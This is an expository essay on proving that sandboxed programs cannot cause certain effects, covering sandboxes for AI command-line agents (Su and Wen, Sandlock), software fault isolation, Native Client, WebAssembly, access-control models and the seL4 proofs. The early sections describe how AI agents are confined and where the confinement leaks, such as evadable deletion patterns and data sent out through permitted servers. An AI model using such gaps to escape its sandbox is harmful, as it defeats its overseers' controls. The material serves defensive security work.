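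These tools matter for AI agents, because an agent may run many commands that no person has reviewed. Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, train AI models to carry out tasks by writing commands for a Linux shell. Each command runs in a sandbox. If P is the process that executes the command, together with all its descendants, W is a working directory and R is a fixed set of system directories, they state the guarantee as follows:

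- writes(P) ⊆ W, so P writes only inside the working directory.
- reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ R, so P reads only from the working directory and the system directories.
- net(P) = ∅, so P has no network connections.

There is also a time limit, after which a separate watchdog process ends the session.

This is a full exclusion claim, because it covers commands that the model has not yet written. Landlock enforces the file rules. For the network, Su and Wen start each command in a new network namespace, a separate set of network interfaces with no outside connection. The command can still make Linux's network calls, but they reach nothing. This is like removing the network card while leaving SEND in the instruction set. A seccomp filter that blocked those calls would remove SEND itself.

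Su and Wen also reject any command whose text matches certain patterns, such as recursive deletion, to guard against damage inside W, which the sandbox permits. The pattern check is fairly weak because the same deletion can be written in many ways, but Landlock and the namespace would confine the command even without this check.

They state this guarantee without proving it, and it depends on the Linux kernel working correctly. The guarantee also covers only P. If a backup program outside the sandbox uploads everything in W, the command's output reaches a network even though net(P) is still empty, so premise 3 fails.

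### Sandlock

Many agents need a network to do their work. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, built a sandbox for agents that run on a developer's own computer, alongside private files. Landlock and seccomp enforce the rules that can be settled before the program starts, such as which directories it may read. A supervisor process outside the sandbox makes the decisions that depend on what the program does, such as which address it is connecting to.

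When a program running under Sandlock tries to connect to a server, the kernel pauses the call. The supervisor copies the destination address out of the program's memory, checks the copy, and uses it to make the connection itself, so another thread can't redirect the connection by changing the original address in the meantime. If Sandlock can't stop such a change from bypassing a rule, it refuses the operation.

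The developer's software can also tighten the rules during a run. For example, it might allow network access while the agent installs packages and remove it when the tests begin. This breaks premise 5, which says the list of operations doesn't change, but the argument still holds if the change only removes operations, because an effect that no operation could produce at the start is still impossible with fewer operations.

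Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup time and started programs about 44 times faster than Docker, a widely used container system. Redis, an in-memory database, handled 75,200 write requests per second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the measurement noise. When the supervisor had to handle each message, the median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, which hardly matters for an agent whose calls to an AI model take between a tenth of a second and ten seconds.

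Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks, such as trying to read a forbidden file, and all ten gave the result the rules required. These results are reassuring about the configuration, but Anderson found this kind of evidence insufficient. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from the threats Sandlock covers, and they recommend a small virtual machine instead for hostile programs that belong to different customers.

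They also point out that a list of permitted servers can be too coarse. An agent allowed to contact an AI company's server could use the same address to pass data to an attacker who has an account there. Sandlock can apply finer rules to web requests, but it can do this for encrypted traffic only if the program accepts a certificate that lets the sandbox read the traffic.

### Masking addresses

Separate processes are safe from each other, but they communicate slowly because each exchange passes through the kernel. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) describes a way to put an untrusted module into the same memory as the program that uses it. Hardware no longer separates the two, so the method, called software fault isolation, changes the module's machine code to make it incapable of writing or jumping outside its own region.

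Each region of memory has addresses that all begin with the same bits. Suppose addresses have eight bits and the module's data occupies the sixteen addresses that begin with 1010, from 10100000 to 10101111. Before each write to a computed address, the compiler inserts two instructions. The first ANDs the address with 00001111, which sets the top four bits to zero and keeps the rest. The second ORs the result with 10100000, which sets the top four bits to 1010.

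| Address the module computed | After AND with 00001111 | After OR with 10100000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10100110 (inside the region) | 00000110 | 10100110 |
| 11000110 (outside) | 00000110 | 10100110 |
| 00011111 (outside) | 00001111 | 10101111 |
| 11110000 (outside) | 00000000 | 10100000 |

An address inside the region stays the same, and any other address becomes one inside it. We don't need to know how the module computed the address, because the top four bits of the result are always 1010 and the other four can only select one of the sixteen permitted locations.

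If a faulty module tries to write outside its own data, masking doesn't report the error. The module writes to the wrong place within its own data and keeps running. Wahbe and colleagues also describe a version that stops the module at the offending instruction, but it inserts four instructions instead of two.

A hostile module might jump straight to the write and skip the masking. To prevent this, the write takes its address from a dedicated register that only the inserted instructions may change. This register always holds an address inside the region, except between the AND and the OR. If the module jumps straight to the write, it writes to the last masked address. If it jumps to the OR, the top bits are already 1010, so the OR changes nothing. The module's jumps go through the same kind of masking, with a separate region for code. Because the module can write only to its data region,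 it cannot alter its own instructions.

The module cannot make system calls directly either. It has to call trusted code in another region, which decides whether each call is safe. A verifier checks all this when the module is loaded and rejects any code it cannot verify, so nobody has to trust the compiler that inserted the masking.

On two types of computer, masking writes and jumps slowed a set of test programs by 4.3% on average. Masking reads as well increased the slowdown to 21.8% on the first and 17.6% on the second. If reads are not masked, the module can read everything in the shared memory but cannot damage it. In return for the slowdown, a call between regions took 1.1 microseconds on the first computer, compared with about 205 microseconds for a round trip between separate processes.

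### Native Client

McCamant and Morrisett explain in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture* that the 1993 method does not carry over directly to x86, the type of processor in most personal computers, because x86 instructions vary in length. The same bytes can mean different things depending on where the processor starts reading. In hexadecimal, the bytes B8 CD 80 00 00 are an instruction that puts a number into a register. If a program jumps to the second byte, the processor reads CD 80, an instruction that makes a system call on Linux, and a check that read the program from the top would miss it.

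Morrisett told The Register (2011) that it was infeasible to check all the possible readings, and that the solution was to force the instructions into a certain alignment. Google used this idea in Native Client, a sandbox for running machine code from websites inside a browser. Yee, Sehr and colleagues (2009), in *Native Client*, describe the rules that a module must satisfy before it may run. The most important are these:

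- Nobody can write to the code once it is in memory.
- No instruction crosses a boundary between 32-byte blocks.
- Every jump with a fixed target goes to the start of an instruction that the validator has checked.
- Every jump with a computed target goes through a masking step, which sets the last five bits of the target to zero.
- The code contains no forbidden instructions, such as the ones that make system calls.

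An address whose last five bits are zero is a multiple of 32, so it starts a block. No instruction crosses from one block into the next, so a checked instruction must start there. Native Client masks these bottom bits to control where in the code a jump can land, and relies on a feature of the x86 hardware to control which region the address falls in. Wahbe and colleagues controlled the region by masking the top bits.

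Yee and colleagues prove, again by induction, that a module which passes can execute only checked instructions. From a checked instruction, the processor can reach the next one in three ways, and the proof has a case for each. It may continue to the following instruction, which the validator checked as it read through the code. It may take a jump with a fixed target, which the validator also checked. Or it may take a jump with a computed target, which leads to the start of a block.

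The validator has fewer than 600 statements of C code, so people can realistically review all of it. It is part of the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Early tests with randomly altered programs still exposed critical defects in it, and The Register reports that a public contest in 2009 also found bugs in Native Client. Google added a second sandbox, which filters system calls, around the first.

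A trusted runtime provides Native Client modules with memory, threads and messaging, but no calls for making network connections. A module therefore cannot open a connection itself, but it can still reach the network through JavaScript in the browser, under the same restrictions as any other web page.

The average slowdown on a standard set of test programs was under 5%, and the worst was about 13%. The padding needed to align the instructions also made the code larger, by more than half in one case.

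### WebAssembly

WebAssembly has since replaced Native Client in browsers. Native Client bans the dangerous parts of a real processor's instruction set, whereas WebAssembly is a new instruction set designed without them. WebAssembly instructions do arithmetic, read and write the module's own memory, and call functions, but none makes a system call or operates a device.

A module's code is separate from its memory, so it cannot rewrite its own instructions. A memory address is a position within the module's memory, and the runtime stops the module if it uses an address past the end. The module calls functions by number and cannot jump into the middle of one.

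To affect anything else, the module needs imports. It lists the outside functions it needs by name, and the host, such as a browser, supplies them when it starts the module. If the only import is a function that shows a number on the screen, the module is like the counter machine with its SHOW instruction. It can compute anything, but it can only display numbers. We can see this from the list of imports, without reading the rest of the module.

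Which behaviours can be ruled out then depends on what the imported functions do and which other programs act on their output (premise 3). The runtime that translates WebAssembly into machine code must also be correct, because the processor can still run all its instructions.

### Permitting a few operations or forbidding many

A designer can list the operations a program may use or the ones it may not. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend listing the permitted operations, a principle they trace to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, because omissions from that list are easier to notice. A program stops working if the designer forgets to permit an operation it needs, and somebody soon complains. Forgetting to forbid an operation doesn't disrupt normal use, so the gap may remain until an attacker finds it.

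The induction is another reason to list permitted operations rather than forbidden ones. The proof has ten cases if the list permits ten operations, but if it forbids ten, the proof needs a case for everything else the machine can do, including operations added later. In 2019 Linux gained io_uring, which lets a program queue file and network operations without making a separate system call for each. A seccomp filter that forbids the older network calls by number does not block network operations queued this way, so it has to forbid io_uring as well. A filter that permitted only a few older calls would have blocked io_uring from the start.

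Native Client's developers had a similar problem with prefixes, which are extra bytes that modify an x86 instruction. An early validator allowed almost any prefix, and some processors froze until someone turned them off and on again. After the developers limited the validator to prefixes with a known use, they could not reproduce the problem. Sandlock's rules about files and servers list what is permitted, but its seccomp filter forbids particular calls and allows the rest, so a future version of Linux might add a call that neither the rules nor the filter covers.

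Short lists of permissions also stop harmless programs. Native Client forbids the ordinary x86 instruction for returning from a function, so it rejects nearly every existing program until someone recompiles it. Adapting a program is often easy, and one video decoder of 11,000 lines needed only about twenty additional lines. Harmless programs that generate machine code as they run are harder to adapt. The verifier of Wahbe and colleagues would reject an unmasked write to a computed address even if that address always fell inside the allowed region. In Sandlock, common programming tools fail until the user gives them access to their temporary directories.

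Landlock and seccomp stop some harmless programs because their rules are about opening files and making connections, while the harm people want to prevent is usually narrower, such as leaking a password. For example, a filter that forbids network connections will also stop a program that connects to a server only to find out the time. Undecidability is not the cause, since both tools act while the program runs, without predicting what it will do.

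## What happens when programs can pass permissions to each other?

A program without network access can still get a message out if another program sends the message for it or gives it permission to use the network. Each sandbox described so far limits one program to a list of operations. When programs work together, we can't rule out a behaviour unless we also know what other programs can do for the sandboxed program and which operations can be added to its list.

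Computer scientists distinguish permission from authority. A program's permissions are the actions it may itself perform on things it can access directly. Its authority is every effect it can cause, either directly or through other programs. Miller's thesis *Robust Composition* (2006) defined the two terms informally, and *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016), by Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, proposed formal definitions.

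Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, illustrate the difference between permission and authority with two programs called Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read the file /etc/passwd, and Bob does not. But if Alice may send messages to Bob, and Alice's code copies the file into those messages, Bob has authority to read it. A list of permissions can therefore omit programs that have access. Miller and Shapiro cite a proposal to give security officers a list of everyone with permission to access a compromised object. If Alice lets Bob use the object through a forwarding program that Alice can later shut off, Bob will not be on the list.

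Someone might also grant Bob permission to read the file directly. Whether this can ever happen depends on the rules for changing permissions.

### The access matrix

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents permissions as a table called an access matrix. It has a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, which can be a file or another subject. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object, such as "read" or "own".

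Programs can change the matrix only through a fixed set of commands. A command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, carries out a fixed sequence of primitive operations, with no loops. The six primitive operations are entering a right into a cell, deleting a right from a cell, creating a subject, creating an object, destroying a subject and destroying an object.

In one of their examples, a program can create a file, which makes it the owner, and an owner can give anyone the right to read, write or execute the file. A program called Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and lets a program called Joe execute the first and read the second:

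| | Sam | Joe | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | none | none | own | own |
| Joe | none | none | execute | read |

Joe cannot pass on permission to read Data, because only a file's owner can do that and no command makes anyone the owner of an existing file. But Joe can copy the contents into a new file and let others read that, so they can get authority to read what is in Data without getting permission to read Data itself.

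Harrison and colleagues ask whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, can enter a particular right into a cell that did not contain it. If none can, they call the matrix safe for that right. An owner can usually grant a right to others, which would make nearly every matrix unsafe, so they suggest removing trusted subjects from the matrix before testing whether it is safe.

It is sometimes easy to prove that nobody will ever gain a particular right. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, gives an example in which a subject called alice owns a file that nobody has the right to read. Only one of the system's six commands can grant the right to read, and it requires the giver to have that right already. By induction over the six commands, nobody will ever have it. This exclusion argument about permissions holds whatever the programs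 do.

### Building a Turing machine out of rights

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every set of commands and every starting matrix. Their proof uses the matrix to imitate a Turing machine. Each square of the tape that the machine has visited becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order. Each subject has a right to itself that represents the symbol on its square. The subject for the square under the machine's head also has a right to itself that represents the machine's current state.

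Each rule of the Turing machine becomes a command. Suppose that in state q, reading X, the machine writes Y, moves left and enters state p. The command checks that one subject owns another and that the second has the rights q and X to itself. It then deletes q and X, enters Y in their place, and gives p to the first subject. The table shows the rights that four subjects have to themselves before and after the command:

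| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | W | X, q | Y | Z, end |
| After | W, p | Y | Y | Z, end |

The "end" right marks the last square visited so far. If the head moves beyond that square, another command creates a new subject, makes the previous last subject its owner, and gives the new subject a blank symbol, the new state and the "end" right.

At most one command applies at any time, so the matrix follows the Turing machine step by step. The right that represents the machine's final state appears if and only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided safety would therefore solve the halting problem. Harrison and colleagues add that when the commands imitate a universal Turing machine, no algorithm can decide safety for every starting matrix, even though the set of commands is fixed.

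Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman did not think their undecidability result should discourage people from verifying operating systems, because they thought people would simply have to study restricted or individual cases. Miller and Shapiro complain that readers often take the paper to show that safety is never decidable. They write that it instead shows that designing undecidable rules is "depressingly easy".

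### Restrictions that make safety decidable

Harrison and colleagues found that an algorithm can decide one restricted case, in which every command performs a single primitive operation. A command that creates a subject then cannot also give it a right or give anyone a right to it. New subjects therefore all start out alike, and the analysis can replace many of them with one.

They also argue that deletions never help to spread a right, because no command checks that a right is absent. The shortest route to a leak therefore only enters rights, one at a time, after creating at most one subject. With g kinds of right, S subjects and O objects (including the subjects), it takes at most g(S + 1)(O + 1) + 1 commands to reach a matrix from which one more command leaks the right. For four kinds of right, two subjects and four objects, the limit is 61. An algorithm can try every sequence of commands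 up to that length.

Tripunitara and Li found a mistake in this proof. Under the original definition, a right also leaks if a subject loses it and then gets it back, so deleting a right can make a leak possible. Their corrected proof allows for somewhat longer sequences, and the question is still decidable. The original proof works if a leak means that the right appears in a cell that did not contain it at the start, and this is probably the kind of leak most people want to know about.

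Limiting each command to one operation is too restrictive for real systems. Even creating a file in the example with Sam and Joe takes two operations, one to create the file and one to record its owner. Another option is to forbid commands that create anything. The matrix then cannot grow, which makes safety decidable, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so deciding it may take far too long.

Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* describes a later result by Harrison and Ruzzo about systems that never delete or destroy anything. Safety is decidable in these systems if each command checks for only one right, but undecidable if commands may check for two. Allowing commands to require two rights, even as an extra precaution, can therefore make it impossible to work out in general where a right will end up.

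### The take-grant model

The take-grant model, which researchers developed in response to this work, fixes the rules in advance. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, published a fast method for it. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, represents the permissions as a graph, in which an arrow from x to y carries the rights that x has to y. Two of these rights are special: take, written t, and grant, written g. There are four rules, and only subjects can apply them:

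- Take: if x has t to y, x can copy any right that y has to z.
- Grant: if x has g to y, x can give y any right that x has to z.
- Create: x can create a new subject or object and have any rights to it.
- Remove: x can delete rights that it has.

In a small graph from Snyder's paper, subject a has g to subject c, and c has g to b. Can a get g to b? It has no take right to c, so it cannot simply copy the right. But a and c can get around this together:

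| Step | Rule applied | Arrow added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a creates an object d | a to d, with t and g |
| 2 | a grants c the right g to d | c to d, with g |
| 3 | c grants d the right g to b | d to b, with g |
| 4 | a takes the right g to b from d | a to b, with g |

A theorem gives the answer without a search for these steps. If every vertex in the graph is a subject, x can get a right to y exactly when some subject already has that right and a chain of arrows labelled t or g connects x to that subject. The arrows can point either way, because cooperating subjects can pass rights backwards through a go-between such as d. Here c has the right, and an arrow labelled g connects a to c. Looking for a chain takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

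Graphs that also contain passive objects, such as files, need more detailed conditions, but checking them still takes only linear time. For example, if c were a file, a could never get the right to b. No vertex has t to c, and none can gain it, because the rules can only copy existing rights to an existing vertex. So no vertex can take anything from c, and c cannot grant anything because it is passive.

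Snyder also defines theft as getting a right without any of its original owners granting it. In the graph above, a cannot steal the right to b, because c has to grant it in step 3.

Unlimited creation is harmless in this model because a new vertex starts out connected only to its creator, so it cannot join two groups that had no connection before. We can analyse the take-grant rules because they can express much less than the commands of Harrison and colleagues. A designer who wants to prove that a program will never get some permission should choose permission-changing rules that are weak enough to allow such a proof.

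These results are about permissions, but Bishop also adds rules for information, which can move even when no permission does. If x can read y, and y is a subject that can read z, then x may learn what is in z because y can pass it on. This is how Bob gets the contents of /etc/passwd from Alice.

### Capability systems

In 1966 Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed an operating system based on capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that names an object and permits specified actions on it. In most such systems, the kernel keeps each program's capabilities in a list that the program cannot write to. The program refers to a capability by its position in the list, so even a made-up number can only select a capability from the program's own list.

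In Miller and Shapiro's version of the model, a program can affect something outside itself only by sending a message to an object for which it has a capability. The message can carry copies of the sender's other capabilities. One program, Alice, can give another, Bob, access to a third, Carol, only if Alice already has capabilities for both Bob and Carol. Apart from capabilities it receives in messages, a program has only those its creator gave it and those for objects it created itself.

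This allows another proof by induction. Suppose the programs and devices on a computer form two groups, and nothing in either group has a capability for anything in the other. There are three cases:

- Ordinary computation creates no capabilities.
- When a program sends a message, the sender, the receiver and everything for which the message carries a capability are in the same group.
- When a program creates another, the new program gets capabilities only from its creator, and only the creator has a capability for it. The new program therefore belongs to its creator's group.

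The groups therefore stay separate forever. If the network card is in the second group, no program in the first can ever send a packet, even with help from the rest of its group. The proof doesn't require reading any program's code, and it covers authority as well as permission because programs can affect each other only through messages.

Capabilities between the two groups matter in both directions. A program in the second group might have a capability for a program in the first and could use it to give that program access to the network card, even if no program in the first group has a capability for anything in the second.

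If a path connects a program to the card, the graph shows only that the program might get access. Miller and Shapiro describe the result of such an analysis as either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". To turn a "maybe" into a "no", someone has to read the code of at least some programs along the path.

### Confinement in EROS

The confinement problem is how to run someone else's program on private data without letting it send the data back to its author. Miller and Shapiro compare the program to a pocket calculator from an untrusted manufacturer. A customer can safely type in financial data because no wires come out of the calculator. In a capability system, the author can supply only the code and the customer can supply all the capabilities when starting the program, so it begins with no connection to its author.

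Programmers may want to include some capabilities with their code. *The EROS Constructor* (Shapiro, 2005) describes how EROS, an operating system based entirely on capabilities, starts new programs with a mechanism called a constructor, which checks the capabilities that each program will start with. In a mailing-list exchange with Brian Brunswick (2005), Shapiro explained that the system can compute whether a program will be confined when it starts, and that the customer can find out the answer.

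EROS also has weak capabilities. According to lecture notes by Heiser (2002), any capability that a program reads through a weak one becomes read-only and weak itself. A program can therefore follow a chain of weak capabilities of any length without gaining the right to write. Brunswick asked whether an object that was supposed to be read-only might secretly save data and leak it. Shapiro (2005) replied that only object types that the kernel implements count as read-only in this sense, so the system enforces the restriction.

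In 2000 Jonathan Shapiro and Sam Weber published a formal verification of this mechanism. They modelled the operations of a class of capability systems that includes EROS, and proved that a program which passes the initial checks stays confined. The proof is by induction, with the constructor's check as the base case and the kernel's operations as the cases of the induction step. The kernel is also fairly small. Shapiro reported in *Consistency Management in the EROS Kernel* that an early version had less than 64 kilobytes of supervisor code. But the proof is about a model, and doesn't show that a kernel's code matches it. Researchers later took up that question for the seL4 kernel.

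### The dispute about confinement

Several researchers have argued that capabilities cannot confine programs at all. In 1984 Earl Boebert made this argument about a military rule that lets programs with a lower clearance send information to programs with a higher one, but not the reverse. Suppose a program Q has secret clearance, a program Bond has top-secret clearance, and a channel runs from Q to Bond. Q could send a capability through the channel instead of data, and Bond could use it to write back to Q.

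Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) reply to the general claim that capability systems cannot limit the spread of access in *Capability Myths Demolished*. They argue correctly that a capability can travel only along an existing connection, so Alice can't give Bob anything if she has no direct or indirect connection to him. But this doesn't answer Boebert, whose example requires a connection between Q and Bond.

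Miller and Shapiro handle that case by putting a small program between Q and Bond. It accepts integers from Q, lets Bond read them, and rejects everything else, including capabilities. The graph alone can't rule out that this program passes capabilities on. Reading its few lines of code does rule that out, without anyone having to read the code of Q or Bond.

If two programs can send each other capabilities directly, the basic rules don't stop them from sharing everything they have, as the critics say. But a system can still confine programs if trusted code controls the connections. Boebert later described the 1984 paper as "no more than an offhand remark", but Fong (2006) still called the criticism common.

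### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from the late 1970s about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Its customers could use a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX, and a customer could give it the name of a file where it would write debugging information.

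The compiler also collected statistics about how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file in the SYSX directory, which also contained the company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL.

A customer who had learned the name of the billing file, (SYSX)BILL, gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging information. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write there. The debugging information then replaced the billing records.

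The customer had no permission to write to (SYSX)BILL, but every step was permitted. Customers were allowed to run the compiler and name a file, and the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. Anyone who looked only at the customer's permissions would have concluded that the customer could not damage the billing records. That argument fails on premise 3 because it leaves out the compiler, which acts on what the customer types.

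Hardy considers having the compiler reject the name (SYSX)BILL, but the SYSX directory contained other sensitive files. Rejecting every name in that directory would have stopped people with a legitimate reason to write there. The code that wrote the debugging information had been correct until somebody gave the compiler its extra permission. Finding the problem then would have meant examining every place where the compiler wrote a file.

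Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose between its own permissions and those of the person running it, but some programs soon needed more than two sets. The rule for deciding whether a program could open a file had grown to include fourteen "ands" and "ors", and by then hardly anyone could have predicted what a change to it would do. Each clause the developers added to allow something new created security problems in programs that had been secure, and each restriction they added stopped legitimate programs from working.

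Hardy's solution is to replace file names with capabilities, which identify a file and also carry permission to open it. A file name only identifies the file, so the operating system has to get the permission from somewhere else, and at Tymshare it used the compiler's. With capabilities, the compiler has one for the statistics file, and the customer supplies one for the debugging file. The customer has no capability for the billing records and so cannot pass one to the compiler.

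Miller and Shapiro point out that ordinary Unix commands already give programs either file names or open files. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives the copying program two names, so it must be able to open any file the user might mention. With "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the user's command shell opens the two files and passes them to the program, which needs no access to other files.

Even with capabilities, Tymshare's customers would have had some authority over the statistics file, because the compiler's entries depended on the programs they gave it. The company wanted that effect. To find out exactly what a customer could make the compiler write there, someone would have to read the compiler's code.

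## Has such a bound been proved for a real system, and what does the proof assume?

Researchers have proved such a bound for seL4, an operating-system kernel that, like EROS, controls access with capabilities. The EROS proof was about a model of the kernel, but the seL4 proofs extend to the C code and, on some processors, to the machine code. They cover every program that could run on the kernel, without anyone having to examine the programs.

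seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it contains only what has to run in privileged mode. File systems, network software and nearly all device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. This keeps the kernel small, and Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, explains why that matters so much: the effort of verification grows with the square of the specification's size. The supervisor that Anderson thought too large to analyse had at least 200,000 instructions. seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code when its developers finished the first proof in 2009.

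### The 2009 proof that the code matches its specification

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. The specification describes what every system call does but not how the code does it. Suppose state a of the specification corresponds to state c of the C program. For every step the code can take from c to a state c′, the proof shows that the specification allows a step from a to a state a′ that corresponds to c′. By induction, every run of the code matches a run that the specification allows.

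The proof also has to account for the programs running on the kernel. Klein and colleagues treat each step by such a program as an arbitrary change to the parts of the machine that the program can access. Any step a real program takes is one of these changes, so the proof covers all programs, including malicious ones.

Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, each of which every kernel operation has to preserve. One is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right type. The whole proof ran to 200,000 lines, which the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked. It took about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4, whereas designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years.

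Student projects and an adaptation to another processor uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the team began verifying it in earnest. Verification found another 144. In one case, the interrupt controller used 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was active, but one line of the kernel tested for zero.

This proof doesn't show that the specification is good. A kernel that let every program use every device could still match its specification. To rule out a behaviour, someone has to prove a further theorem about what the specification allows.

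### The 2011 theorems about permissions

Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, supplied two such theorems in 2011. Both refer to a policy, which is a graph that the system's designer draws. The designer groups programs and kernel objects under labels, and the arrows between labels show which rights one group may have to another. The theorems are:

- Integrity: a kernel call changes only what the policy allows the calling program to change.
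- Authority confinement: if the permissions in the system are within the policy before a kernel call, they are still within it afterwards.

Integrity alone would be of little use, because a program might gain new permissions and then use them. Authority confinement rules this out, so the two results together hold over any sequence of calls. Between calls, the page tables limit which memory a program can write to. If the policy doesn't connect a program's group with the group containing the network card and its driver, the program can never change anything in that second group. The theorems hold for all kernel calls and all suitable policies, whatever the program's own code is.

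Sewell and colleagues illustrate this with a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks with different security classifications, without letting information pass between them. Its router is a complete copy of Linux, with millions of lines of code that nobody could verify, but the theorems still limit what it can change. Each time the user switches networks, a small program called the router manager starts a fresh router and gives it access to one network. The manager has enough authority to break the policy, so the theorems don't apply to it, and someone has to verify its code.

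The theorems also don't apply to every policy. If one program can send capabilities to another, the policy must treat each as having complete control over the other, so in practice they must share a label. Programs that distrust each other can therefore exchange data but not capabilities.

The team had twice tried to prove that seL4 follows the take-grant model directly. A single kernel call corresponds to several take-grant steps, and capabilities may move or disappear between steps, which made the steps hard to combine. Comparing each state with a fixed policy avoided this problem. The new proof took ten person-months and required no changes to the kernel's code.

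### The 2013 theorem about information

Integrity limits what programs can change, but a program might still obtain secret information it has no permission to read. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues addressed this in *seL4* (2013). They divide the system into partitions and assume that all the software in them is malicious and cooperating, and that it has the code and configuration of the entire system but not the contents of other partitions.

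Their theorem compares pairs of states that the system can reach. A partition's contents after a step can depend only on its earlier contents, the scheduler (which decides which partition runs), and the running partition if the policy allows that one to send it information. If all of these are the same in two states, the partition's contents will also be the same after the next step, whatever data the remaining partitions hold.

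The work took about 51 person-months and revealed several ways for information to pass between partitions that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel destroys an object when a program deletes the last capability for it. A program that deleted its own capability could therefore find out whether another partition still had one. Murray and colleagues prevented this by requiring a spare copy of every capability that crosses between partitions, stored where no program can delete it.

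### The assumptions

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the project's assumptions. The table combines this list with the conditions in the 2011 and 2013 papers and shows which premise of the exclusion argument would fail if each assumption were false.

| Assumption | Proofs that need it | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware works as the formal model predicts | All | 2: each operation does only what its description says |
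| The assembly code, including its handling of caches, is correct | All | 2 |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a correct state | All | 1: all operations are listed |
| No device overwrites the kernel's memory | All | 5: nobody changes the list |
| The system starts with permissions that fit a suitable policy | 2011, 2013 | 3: every connection is listed |
| Only the timer can interrupt the processor, and the spare capabilities exist | 2013 | 3 |
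| The model includes every channel that could carry information | 2013 | 3 |

The start-up code provides the base case of the induction. If it left a program with access to a device that the policy doesn't mention, the proofs would show only that the system preserves a state that was wrong from the start. An instruction missing from the hardware model would also make premise 1 false.

The assumption about devices matters in practice. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified versions accounts for an IOMMU, which could keep a network card out of the kernel's memory. Someone therefore has to verify or trust the driver of any card that can write to memory. Even a program without access to the card would depend on that driver, because a mistake in it could overwrite the kernel.

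The project's members know that the last assumption in the table is false. The model doesn't represent time in any detail, so the proof doesn't rule out a program signalling by varying how long its work takes. The correctness and integrity proofs don't need this assumption.

No row corresponds to premise 4, which requires that the behaviour can be stated as an effect on a listed device. Changing a protected object fits that description. But Heiser points out that nobody could prove that the theorems capture everything people want from the kernel, because those expectations are informal.

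More work can remove some assumptions. The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler was correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes an automatic proof that the compiled machine code matches the C code, which removes the need to trust the compiler or the linker.

### Where the bugs have been

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code, in testing or in use, since 2009. People have found small defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out, including start-up code and code that relies on assumptions about hardware and compilers. This is the project's own account, but the code has been open source since 2014, so others have been able to attack it.

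Recent releases fit the same pattern. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a flaw that could crash the kernel on Armv7 processors. When a program used an out-of-date capability to request cache maintenance on memory, the kernel didn't check that the memory was still mapped. The proofs assume that cache operations are used correctly. For version 17.0.0, the developers audited code outside the scope of the proofs. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the AI company Anthropic reported a number of the problems they fixed.

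The seL4 proofs have grown to well over a million lines. In June 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, completed a correctness proof on RISC-V processors for a version of the kernel that can guarantee programs a share of processor time. On 21 August, it completed the information-flow proof for 64-bit Arm processors. Heiser reported that, as of March 2026, the proofs covered only one processor core and work on several cores was in progress. NIO, a Chinese carmaker, uses seL4 in its electric cars.

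### Proving the checker or the language correct

Such a bound can also be proved outside a kernel. In 2012 Greg Morrisett and colleagues published RockSalt, a replacement for the validator in Google's Native Client, with a machine-checked proof. They wrote a formal model of part of the x86 instruction set and proved that any code the checker accepts obeys the sandbox's rules when it runs on that model. Users therefore have to trust the processor model instead of the checker's code. RockSalt was also smaller and faster than Google's validator.

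In 2018 Conrad Watt published a machine-checked proof about the WebAssembly language itself. WebAssembly's checker assigns types to instructions to make sure, for example, that an addition receives two numbers. Watt proved that under the language's rules, a program that passes this check always has a defined next step unless it has finished or stopped with a defined error. His work on the proof exposed several mistakes in the official specification and led to changes in it. That specification was already written in mathematical notation, so a precise list of operations can still be wrong.

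In proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in 1997, the host publishes a safety policy, and the supplier sends a program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The host works out from the program's text what the proof has to establish, then checks that it does. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the supplier does most of the work, and the host doesn't have to trust the supplier. If someone tampers with the program on the way, either the proof no longer fits and the host rejects the program, or the altered program still obeys the policy.

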